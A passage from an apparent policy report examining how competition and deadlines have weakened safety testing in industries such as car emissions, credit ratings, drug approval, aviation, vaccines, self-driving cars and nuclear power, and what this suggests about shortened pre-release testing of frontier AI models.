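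Companies can also have reasons to be careful that do not depend on their rivals. Customers may pay more for a safe product or leave after an accident, but only if they can judge its safety and are themselves at risk. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, provided that victims can trace the harm and the company has enough money to compensate them. An insurer can charge a careless company higher yearly premiums, so the company pays for the risk before any accident happens. To set those premiums, the insurer needs enough data on past losses or good enough inspections. A company may also protect its reputation to protect its future profits, but this incentive is weaker if it expects to lose its market soon or if its carelessness is unlikely to be discovered.

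### When the customer picks the tester

New York's car emissions tests are a case where customers want a lenient tester. The state licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages make far more from servicing and repairs, which can cost an owner over $2,000 a year, and an owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared garages by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

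Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so roughly one more car passed out of every hundred that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

Several comparisons suggest that competition explains the pattern, though other explanations are possible, such as stations learning tricks from their neighbours. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility, cannot lose customers, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Rivals also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. The effect was almost entirely confined to cars built before 2001, because newer cars faced a tighter test that made cheating harder.

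New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Three-quarters of new stations closed within two years, and they could not attract customers with low prices. Their stronger response to rivals resembles the behaviour of players who had fallen behind in the race experiment. This suggests that officials should watch AI developers trying to break into the market as well as the leaders.

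Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it directly. Each rival also adds little to the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies they cite, from California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Much of the problem may therefore come from letting customers choose their tester, with competition making it somewhat worse. Stations with no rival within 0.2 miles usually have others further away, so the study cannot show how strict a true monopolist would be.

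Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations, because the customer is a company and the tester makes a difficult judgment about a future risk. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Investors use the rating for free and want it to be accurate, but the company wants it to be high. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business. Then a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

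*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch's share rose by a typical 14 percentage points, the two older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of one step, for instance from A− to A, for about one company in five. After accounting for each company's finances and permanent differences between companies, the estimate fell to about one in nine and became less certain.

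The ratings also predicted defaults less well. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that the agencies rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those they rated as sound, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. This loss of accuracy is more worrying than the rise in ratings, because investors could have adjusted if all the ratings had risen by one step, but they could not recover information that the ratings no longer held.

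Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that defaults there were not harder to predict to begin with. They also found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing, and got similar results when they used only the growth that Fitch's 1995 market share would have predicted. These findings make a good but incomplete case for cause and effect. Only about 1% of the companies in the sample defaulted within three years, so the comparison of default rates rests on few events.

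Their main explanation is that an agency expecting large profits for many years has a reason to protect its reputation by being accurate. A new competitor reduces those future profits, which makes a good reputation less valuable. The incentive to be accurate is weaker still because people can take years to discover mistakes. If AI developers could choose among competing evaluators, adding more evaluators might therefore make tests less reliable.

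### When the tester works against a clock

Competition between developers affects tests mainly by shortening them. The best evidence on short reviews comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff do not work for the companies they judge. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and the FDA promises to meet deadlines for its decisions. In 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for the most urgent drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

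In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

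Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five warnings, said that the FDA's own records had missed others, and published a corrected analysis. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had problems, against 5% of the 226 others. The rate was three times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, down from almost five times before the correction. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change the result noticeably. In the corrected data, only 28% of approvals came near a deadline, which seems inconsistent with the FDA's claim of a "vast majority", though the two sides may have been counting different things.

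Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more years of data. They first showed that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. For urgent drugs still under review, the monthly rate of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the decision was due, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

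The researchers then compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. They suggest that reviews suffer most in their last stage, when staff settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage known risks.

This finding is also disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they saw as errors in the data and added other factors that might explain the results. They then found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral. Another possible explanation for the link is that drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to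 review and so reach the deadline more often.

There is good evidence that the FDA rushed drug decisions before deadlines, but it is uncertain whether this harmed patients. It is worth checking for the same rush in AI testing. If evaluators with a 30-day window finish most of their reviews in the last few days, the window is probably too short for at least some models. Officials could record when each test finished and which planned tests nobody ran. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug or let a deadline pass, but under the current voluntary US scheme, an AI developer can release its model when the time is up.

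### When profits fall

A company can also neglect safety because it is short of money, whether or not a rival is close. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and more incidents (less serious safety events), and the link was strongest for smaller airlines. Competition could therefore affect safety by reducing profits. But Rose measured airlines' finances, including profits, and something else, such as poor management, could lower both profits and safety.

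A later study by Peter Madsen compared the financial results of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 with each airline's own target. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, however, airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than the target. Every 10% of distance from the target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. An airline that just misses its target may be tempted to close the gap by saving a little on maintenance or training, but one far below it cannot close the gap that way.

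Both studies could be right, since an airline can be short of money without being just short of its target. The studies also cover different periods, and accidents are rare enough that results can depend on the method. Both are only a weak guide to AI. A developer that is losing money deserves some attention, but so does one that is a few weeks from a launch date or a few points short of a rival's score.

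### A competitive industry that stayed safe

Fears that competition would make nuclear power less safe did not come true in the United States. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities could largely recover their costs from customers, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, and some policymakers worried that they would cut spending on safety.

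Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at reactors that were not. This comparison controls for permanent differences between plants and for changes that affected the whole industry. Safety did not worsen after the sales, and some measures improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

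The likely reason is that an unsafe reactor loses money. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells nothing until it restarts, and market prices made those lost days more expensive for its owner. Federal inspectors also work at every plant, and the regulator can order a plant to close, so better maintenance served both safety and profit. One large limitation of the study is that major nuclear accidents are so rare that Hausman had to rely on lesser events, such as unplanned shutdowns, which a company could avoid while neglecting protection against a catastrophe. The owners were also not racing to invent anything, so none of them could gain a lasting lead by skipping a test.

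### What separates the bad results from the good

The five cases differ in who has power over the tester, in how quickly a failure shows, and in who pays for it.

| Case | Who has power over the tester | When a failure shows | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on safety or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Car owners, who can go elsewhere | Hardly ever | The public | More lenient with more rivals |
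| Credit ratings | Companies that pay for the rating | After years | Investors | Ratings higher and less accurate |
| Drug reviews | Congress, through deadlines tied to fees | After months or years | Patients, then drug companies | More decisions at the deadline; harm disputed |
| Airlines | A public regulator, alongside the airline's own checks | At once, in a crash | Passengers and the airline | Worse at low profits in one study, mixed in another |
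| Nuclear plants | A public regulator that owners cannot replace | At once for a shutdown | The owner for a shutdown, the public for a major accident | No worse, in some ways better |

Competition did the clearest damage where the company or person being tested could switch to another tester. This finding applies well to AI. A developer that tests its own models has more power over the tester than any car owner has. Private evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer may not renew its agreement with a strict one. CAISI and AISI do not need developers' business, but they need their consent, which gives developers a weaker form of the same power. Officials judging an external test should therefore ask who chose the evaluator and what the evaluator would lose by reporting a bad result.

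The ease of cheating also mattered. In New York, a slightly stricter rule for newer cars almost eliminated the effect of competition, even though garages had the same rivals and customers. AI evaluations leave testers much more discretion than emissions tests do. A tester can choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and each choice can make a dangerous capability look weaker. Fixing these choices in advance would leave less room for leniency, even if the market stayed the same.

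The visibility of failures varies more in AI than in any of the five cases. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim may notice within days. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, investigators may never find out which model it was, or whether the person needed one. Outsiders have no way to know that a test was never run unless the developer has to say what it tested. Reputation and liability should work fairly well for frequent, traceable failures and badly for rare catastrophes, which governments most need warning of. Even in aviation, where crashes are impossible to hide, the public learned of the flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX only after people had died.

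When an AI model fails, its developer may lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw the product. A company might therefore keep testing hard for mistakes that annoy its users even while it cuts other tests. But most of the damage from a large cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on people who never bought the model. The nuclear result applies to AI only if a government can make carelessness expensive before any disaster, as inspectors do when they shut down a reactor. No government's testing body has comparable power over a frontier model today.

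None of the research on these five cases observed a race of the kind Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which companies skip precautions to be first. Garages and rating agencies became lenient to please customers, and the drug reviewers hurried to meet a deadline. The number of rivals, the behaviour of newcomers and the cost of losing customers had roughly the effects the models predict, but the sizes of those effects cannot be applied to AI. With one more garage on the street, garages let through about one more failing car in a hundred, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for one more frontier developer.

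## What aircraft, vaccines, self-driving cars and nuclear power show

Statistical studies can show that competition shifts the average test result, but rarely how a particular company came to weaken a check or who noticed. Accident investigators can read internal emails and question staff, so their reports provide some of that detail. However, the reports mostly cover companies that had a disaster. Other companies may have taken the same shortcuts without having one, so the reports are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often.

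### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told staff that Boeing would probably design a new aircraft rather than put new engines on its competing model, the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an analyst's estimate that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

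Airlines save money if pilots who fly the older 737 can switch to the new one without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest had used all its options. The project's chief engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a design objective.

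The new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. Most pilots did not know it existed. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

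People inside Boeing had seen the danger. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within 4 seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the new version.

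The FAA could see little of this because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. It allows certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, to judge on its behalf whether a design meets its rules. At least four of them knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing colleagues dismissed another concern, about repeated activation, that came up after a test flight in 2016. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure. Boeing could legally withhold much of this information from the FAA, including the test result, and both later suggested that the certification had followed the rules.

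Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Better information before certification might have prevented both crashes, but the second also happened because the FAA was slow to act on what it knew.

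The committee's findings had five themes: competition, faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among the authorized representatives, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. The evidence that competition mattered is strongest for the decision to update an old aircraft, the training target and the schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. Competition alone does not explain why MCAS used one sensor when the aircraft carried two. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own records, so the facts are more reliable than the committee's judgments about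 motive.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. It also gives the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees act on the agency's behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with their work. The law dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, and Boeing's manufacturing problems continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing.

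### The Cutter polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had succeeded in a large field trial. The US government licensed six manufacturers within hours. Less than two weeks later, doctors were reporting polio in children who had just received the vaccine.

The hurry came mostly from the public and officials, and much less from rivalry between companies. Polio paralysed thousands of American children in a bad year, and the summer polio season was close. Manufacturers had already produced and stored vaccine under provisional rules, ready to ship once they had licences. *The Cutter Incident 1955*, an unsigned web history, reports that Salk's production instructions were cut from 55 pages to five because of pressure from the government and health departments. The source is weak, but the cut would fit the general haste.

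Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde and then testing samples for live virus. For the field trial, the government's laboratory and Salk's had also tested each batch. After licensing, the Laboratory of Biologics Control, a small part of the National Institutes of Health, released most batches after reading the manufacturer's records, whether or not it had tested them itself. Companies had to send records only for batches they wanted to sell. One company, Cutter Laboratories, had seen about a third of its batches fail, and the officials who licensed it did not know. The web history blames Cutter for not reporting the failures, but the rules did not require it to.

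The failed batches mattered because they suggested that batches that passed might also be contaminated. A test of a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a batch contains one live virus particle for every 10 litres, spread at random. A half-litre sample will contain none about 95% of the time, but a 100-litre batch, enough for 100,000 doses of one millilitre, will contain about ten particles. If a third of a company's batches fail such a test, some of the others have probably passed by luck. Similarly, an AI model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs will pass a 500-run test about 95% of the time, and will then do it about 100 times in a million uses.

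At least one scientist at the government laboratory, Bernice Eddy, had seen monkeys become paralysed after receiving samples of Cutter's vaccine, but the warning did not stop the government from licensing it.

Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, 15 days after the announcement. Counts of the harm differ:

| Source | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Public Health Service, soon after the event | 79 vaccinated children and 90 of their contacts with polio |
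| National Archives teaching site | About 164 people paralysed and 10 dead |
| Epidemiologists' study published in 1963 | More than 250 cases of polio |

The first count comes from Time's *Medicine Cutter Verdict* and the second from DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*. The third is the total that Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed to Cutter's vaccine. DocsTeach also estimates that live virus infected 200,000 people. According to other histories, 200,000 children received the defective vaccine and about 40,000 became ill, mostly mildly. The numbers differ even though investigators knew the product and the disease and had a list of batches, and harm from an AI model would usually be harder to count.

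The Public Health Service traced the excess cases to six of Cutter's 17 batches. It could not establish exactly what went wrong, but it ruled out contamination after manufacture and testing. Time reported its conclusion that Cutter had failed to kill all the virus and that weaknesses in the tests had let the live virus through. Its findings do not point to competition as a cause. The government's haste probably did more than competition to weaken the checks, because officials dropped safeguards they had used in the trial.

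The case also shows a government unready for a sudden advance despite a year's notice. The trial had begun in spring 1954, and everyone knew roughly when to expect the results. The administration had a process for issuing licences but no workable plan for distributing a scarce vaccine that so many parents wanted. Oveta Culp Hobby, the secretary of health, later told Congress that nobody could have foreseen the demand. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it arranged to test a new model without deciding what to do if the model turns out to have a dangerous capability.

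Some of the response was fast. Within days of the first reports, the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir organised national polio surveillance. His team matched cases sent in by state health departments to manufacturers and batches, and found that the problem was mainly with Cutter's vaccine. The government paused vaccination in May, reviewed each manufacturer and resumed within weeks under stricter controls. It also replaced the laboratory with a new, independent division in the same institutes. Another online history, also called *The Cutter Incident*, credits the episode with bringing about effective federal regulation of vaccines. It adds that a court made Cutter pay compensation without finding the company negligent. Such liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that the rules do not cover.

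### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel was streaming a television show on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

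The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change erased the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid sudden stops after false alarms, and not to brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable. The car hit her at 39 mph. If the car had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software predicted the collision, it would have hit her at under 20 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to reach full force.

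Uber had removed other protections too. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving tests, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided the woman in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones.

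Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing the road away from crossings, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of doing so. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff and no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Regulators could see almost none of this. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. Federal officials invited companies to submit assessments of their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

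NTSB investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, as contributing factors. They did not blame competition, and came closest when they reported Uber's explanation that using one operator per car let it run more test cars.

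The argument that a race contributed to the crash therefore rests on other evidence. In November 2017, Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, began running cars in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel. Press reports after the crash said Uber's cars needed human help far more often than Waymo's. In the race experiment described earlier, players who had fallen behind took more risks. But nobody has shown that Uber would have kept the second operator if it had been ahead, so the case is much stronger evidence of bad safety management than of a race to the bottom.

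Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it had two people in each car, Volvo's braking switched on, live monitoring of the driver's attention and a top speed of 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, the improved software started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash. Pennsylvania introduced a review of companies' test plans, partly because of the crash. Arizona, where the crash happened, had not changed its rules by the time the investigators reported.

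The NTSB can only make recommendations, and the federal road safety regulator did not adopt the NTSB's proposal for mandatory safety assessments. In 2021, however, the regulator began requiring companies to report crashes. Oversight after accidents now seems more active. For example, both agencies opened investigations after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

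### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The US nuclear industry is the best example of companies building a shared system of checks after an accident. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on public health, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

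Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the cooling too soon. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that this could uncover the core under other conditions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a regulator that concentrated on equipment and neglected the people running it. Each company had too little reason or opportunity to learn from another's near miss. Competition was not the problem, since utilities then had regional monopolies.

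By the end of 1979, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants, who spend about two weeks watching how people work and then help grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but it has shown them to the heads of all the utilities at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant gets a bad grade therefore has to answer to peers who understand what it means.

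Embarrassment alone would probably not have been enough. Every utility stood to lose a lot from an accident at any plant, because another serious one could have turned the public against them all. Federal law also makes all reactor owners contribute if damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance, and the bill could exceed $100 million per reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The industry's mutual insurer also ties its premiums to INPO's grades, so a poor inspection costs a utility money straight away.

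The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, backed up this system. At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure achieved much more once the commission had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management, the top executives left, and the plant stayed closed for two years.

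The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The commission had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner, and its inspector general concluded that wanting to spare the company the cost had strongly influenced that decision. INPO had not found the damage on its visits either.

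The average American reactor had several emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Tighter regulation and growing experience contributed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Even so, the Peach Bottom case suggests that voluntary schemes, such as the White House accord on AI of September 2026, will be weak unless someone can penalize companies that ignore them.

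AI developers face some of the same risk as the utilities, since a disaster caused by one could bring strict rules for all. But the utilities did not compete for customers when they founded INPO. The head of an AI company might use a rival's bad grade to win its customers, which would make every developer less willing to let the others inspect it.

### Warning signs to look for in AI

Before each accident, someone had information that should have caused alarm, but the people with the power to act either did not receive it or did not act on it. The table lists signs of this problem that officials could look for at an AI developer.

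| What happened | Possible sign in AI | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing promised a customer money if the regulator required simulator training | A contract or launch date that depends on a good test result | Dates and deals agreed before testing ended |
| Boeing described MCAS as part of an existing system | A developer calls a much stronger model a minor update, so it gets fewer tests | Its scores compared with the last fully tested model |
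| Boeing made MCAS more powerful and did not repeat the failure analysis | The released model differs from the tested checkpoint | A record of changes made after each test |
| Cutter submitted only the batches that passed | Reports include only completed, favourable tests | A list of all tests planned, run, failed and abandoned |
| Officials licensed six manufacturers within hours | A government tester signs off faster than it can read the evidence | Time and staff spent on each review |
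| Uber switched off Volvo's braking and removed the second operator | A developer drops a safeguard before its replacement works | Safeguards removed in the past year, and the reasons |
| Uber filmed its operators but rarely watched | A developer stores records of what its AI agents do, but few people or systems check them | The share of records reviewed, and what reviewers found |
| Boeing's representatives felt pressure and kept concerns inside the company | Safety staff leave, or stop raising objections | Confidential interviews with testers |
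| A near miss at Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island | One developer finds a dangerous behaviour and others do not hear of it | Incidents shared with other developers and with government |

No single sign proves that a developer is cutting corners. A company may spend fewer hours on testing because it has automated the work, and an employee may leave for a better job. Officials should be more worried when several signs appear together, especially just before a release. If they can request only one thing, it should be the full list of tests, including failed and unfinished ones. The government would have learned more from Cutter's failed batches than from all the records it received.

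### Where the comparison fails

AI lacks the settled standards that made some of these failures visible. The FAA had set out how quickly a pilot should respond, so investigators could show that a pilot in Boeing's own test took over six seconds too long. AI evaluators have not agreed on how much help with a cyberattack is too much, or how many attempts a test should allow, so a developer can run a weak test without breaking any standard.

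AI also lacks a long record of accidents. Nuclear inspectors can check their grades against decades of shutdowns and equipment failures, and insurers can use the same data to set premiums. Serious AI incidents are few and varied, and some may never become known. For now, an AI version of INPO would have to grade companies on their practices, with little evidence about which ones prevent disasters.

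AI models also change more often than aircraft or vaccines. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, and a vaccine manufacturer tries to make every batch the same. AI developers release a new model every few months, and an existing model can gain abilities when users give it new tools or more computing power. A licence for a fixed design would quickly go out of date. Uber's self-driving software is the most similar of the four cases in this respect, because it changed during testing on public roads.

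Cutter could also recall its vaccine, and the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country with one order, but no one can recall an open-weight model, or a closed one whose weights have been stolen. Surveillance after release, which worked well in 1955, would help officials warn the public about such a model but would not let them withdraw it.

The dangers also differ in kind. MCAS, the vaccine, the test car and the reactor all failed to do what their makers intended. A model that helps a criminal break into a network may be working perfectly, and better engineering could make it more useful to the criminal. Quality control like that used to fix the polio vaccine can reduce unintended behaviour, but governments also need to decide who may use capabilities that are dangerous even when they work properly.

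AI is easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because an evaluator can run a model thousands of times and keep a complete record, whereas Boeing needed a pilot and a simulator for each trial of MCAS. Designing a good test is the slow part, as AISI found with Zero Energy. A short testing window is therefore most harmful when a model has new abilities that nobody has built tests for yet.

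## Checking whether AI developers are cutting safety work

Even without settled testing standards, an official can check five things that would probably change if a developer weakened its safety work: how long testers have, how much access they get, whether the version they test is the one on sale, the date of the safety report, and the company's written promises. Each can also change for harmless reasons.

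| Indicator | What to ask the developer for | A harmless reason for a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | The date each tester got the model, and the release date | The update is small, or automated tests finish sooner |
| Tested version | Results for the exact version on sale | Later changes only fixed minor faults |
| Testers' access | Usage limits, how many testers share them, and whether safeguards were off | Wider access would make theft of the model easier |
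| Safety report | Its publication date, next to the release date | The model is weaker than one the company has already reported on |
| Written promises | Old and new versions side by side, with reasons | The old rule wasted testers' time |

An official can compare the answers with the developer's own safety framework, but not every framework covers the timing of evaluations. METR lists timing among the frameworks' common elements, along with the conditions for halting development. If a framework omits timing, the developer might be able to leave very little time for testing without breaking its commitments.

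### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days because of competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

OpenAI gave a different explanation for changing its tests. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published shortly after the reports, the company wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built automated evaluations to keep up, and that experts would still do "deep dives" to check that these measured the right things. Automation could make tests shorter without making them worse, but the explanation also confirms that OpenAI was fitting its tests to a faster pace of releases.

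Automation saves the most time on tests that a computer can run and score, such as hacking exercises, and much less on tests that need people or a laboratory. Anthropic (2026), explaining changes to its safety framework, wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the results are not enough to show that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. When developers have little time for testing, they are therefore most likely to leave out the tests that matter most for biological weapons.

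Developers can also measure a testing window in more than one way. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o before its release, some of them for several months. They used snapshots from different stages of training, so a tester with months of access may have had only days with a version close to the final model. Officials should ask how long testers had access to each version.

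By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. In the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they had far less time before releases than they used to, sometimes days instead of weeks, but they did not name the developers. Researchers often had to share a single access point with other testers, and its usage limits kept them from running large evaluations in time.

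Because of such limits, the number of completed attempts is a better guide to the quality of a test than the number of days. AISI, for example, allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network simulations, so ten attempts can use a billion. Suppose a developer caps access at 200,000 tokens a minute and five evaluators share it equally. Each gets about 58 million tokens a day, so it may need 17 days for ten attempts and might finish only four in a 7-day window. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, as Claude Mythos Preview did on AISI's first simulation, the chance that every attempt fails is about 24% with four attempts and 3% with ten.

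Evaluators are also running out of tests that are hard enough, a problem that would exist even if no developer were in a hurry. According to Axios, someone asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

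Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because developers grant access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan said. This gives an evaluator reason to accept a short window without complaint, so officials should not assume from its silence that it had enough time.

### Missing safety reports

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The promise covered only frontier models, and OpenAI itself decided which models those were, so the release did not break it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that developers were using technical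 definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

Officials could avoid this argument by asking for a report on any model that scores clearly higher than the last one the developer fully tested, whatever the developer calls it. Without the missing report, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped the tests.

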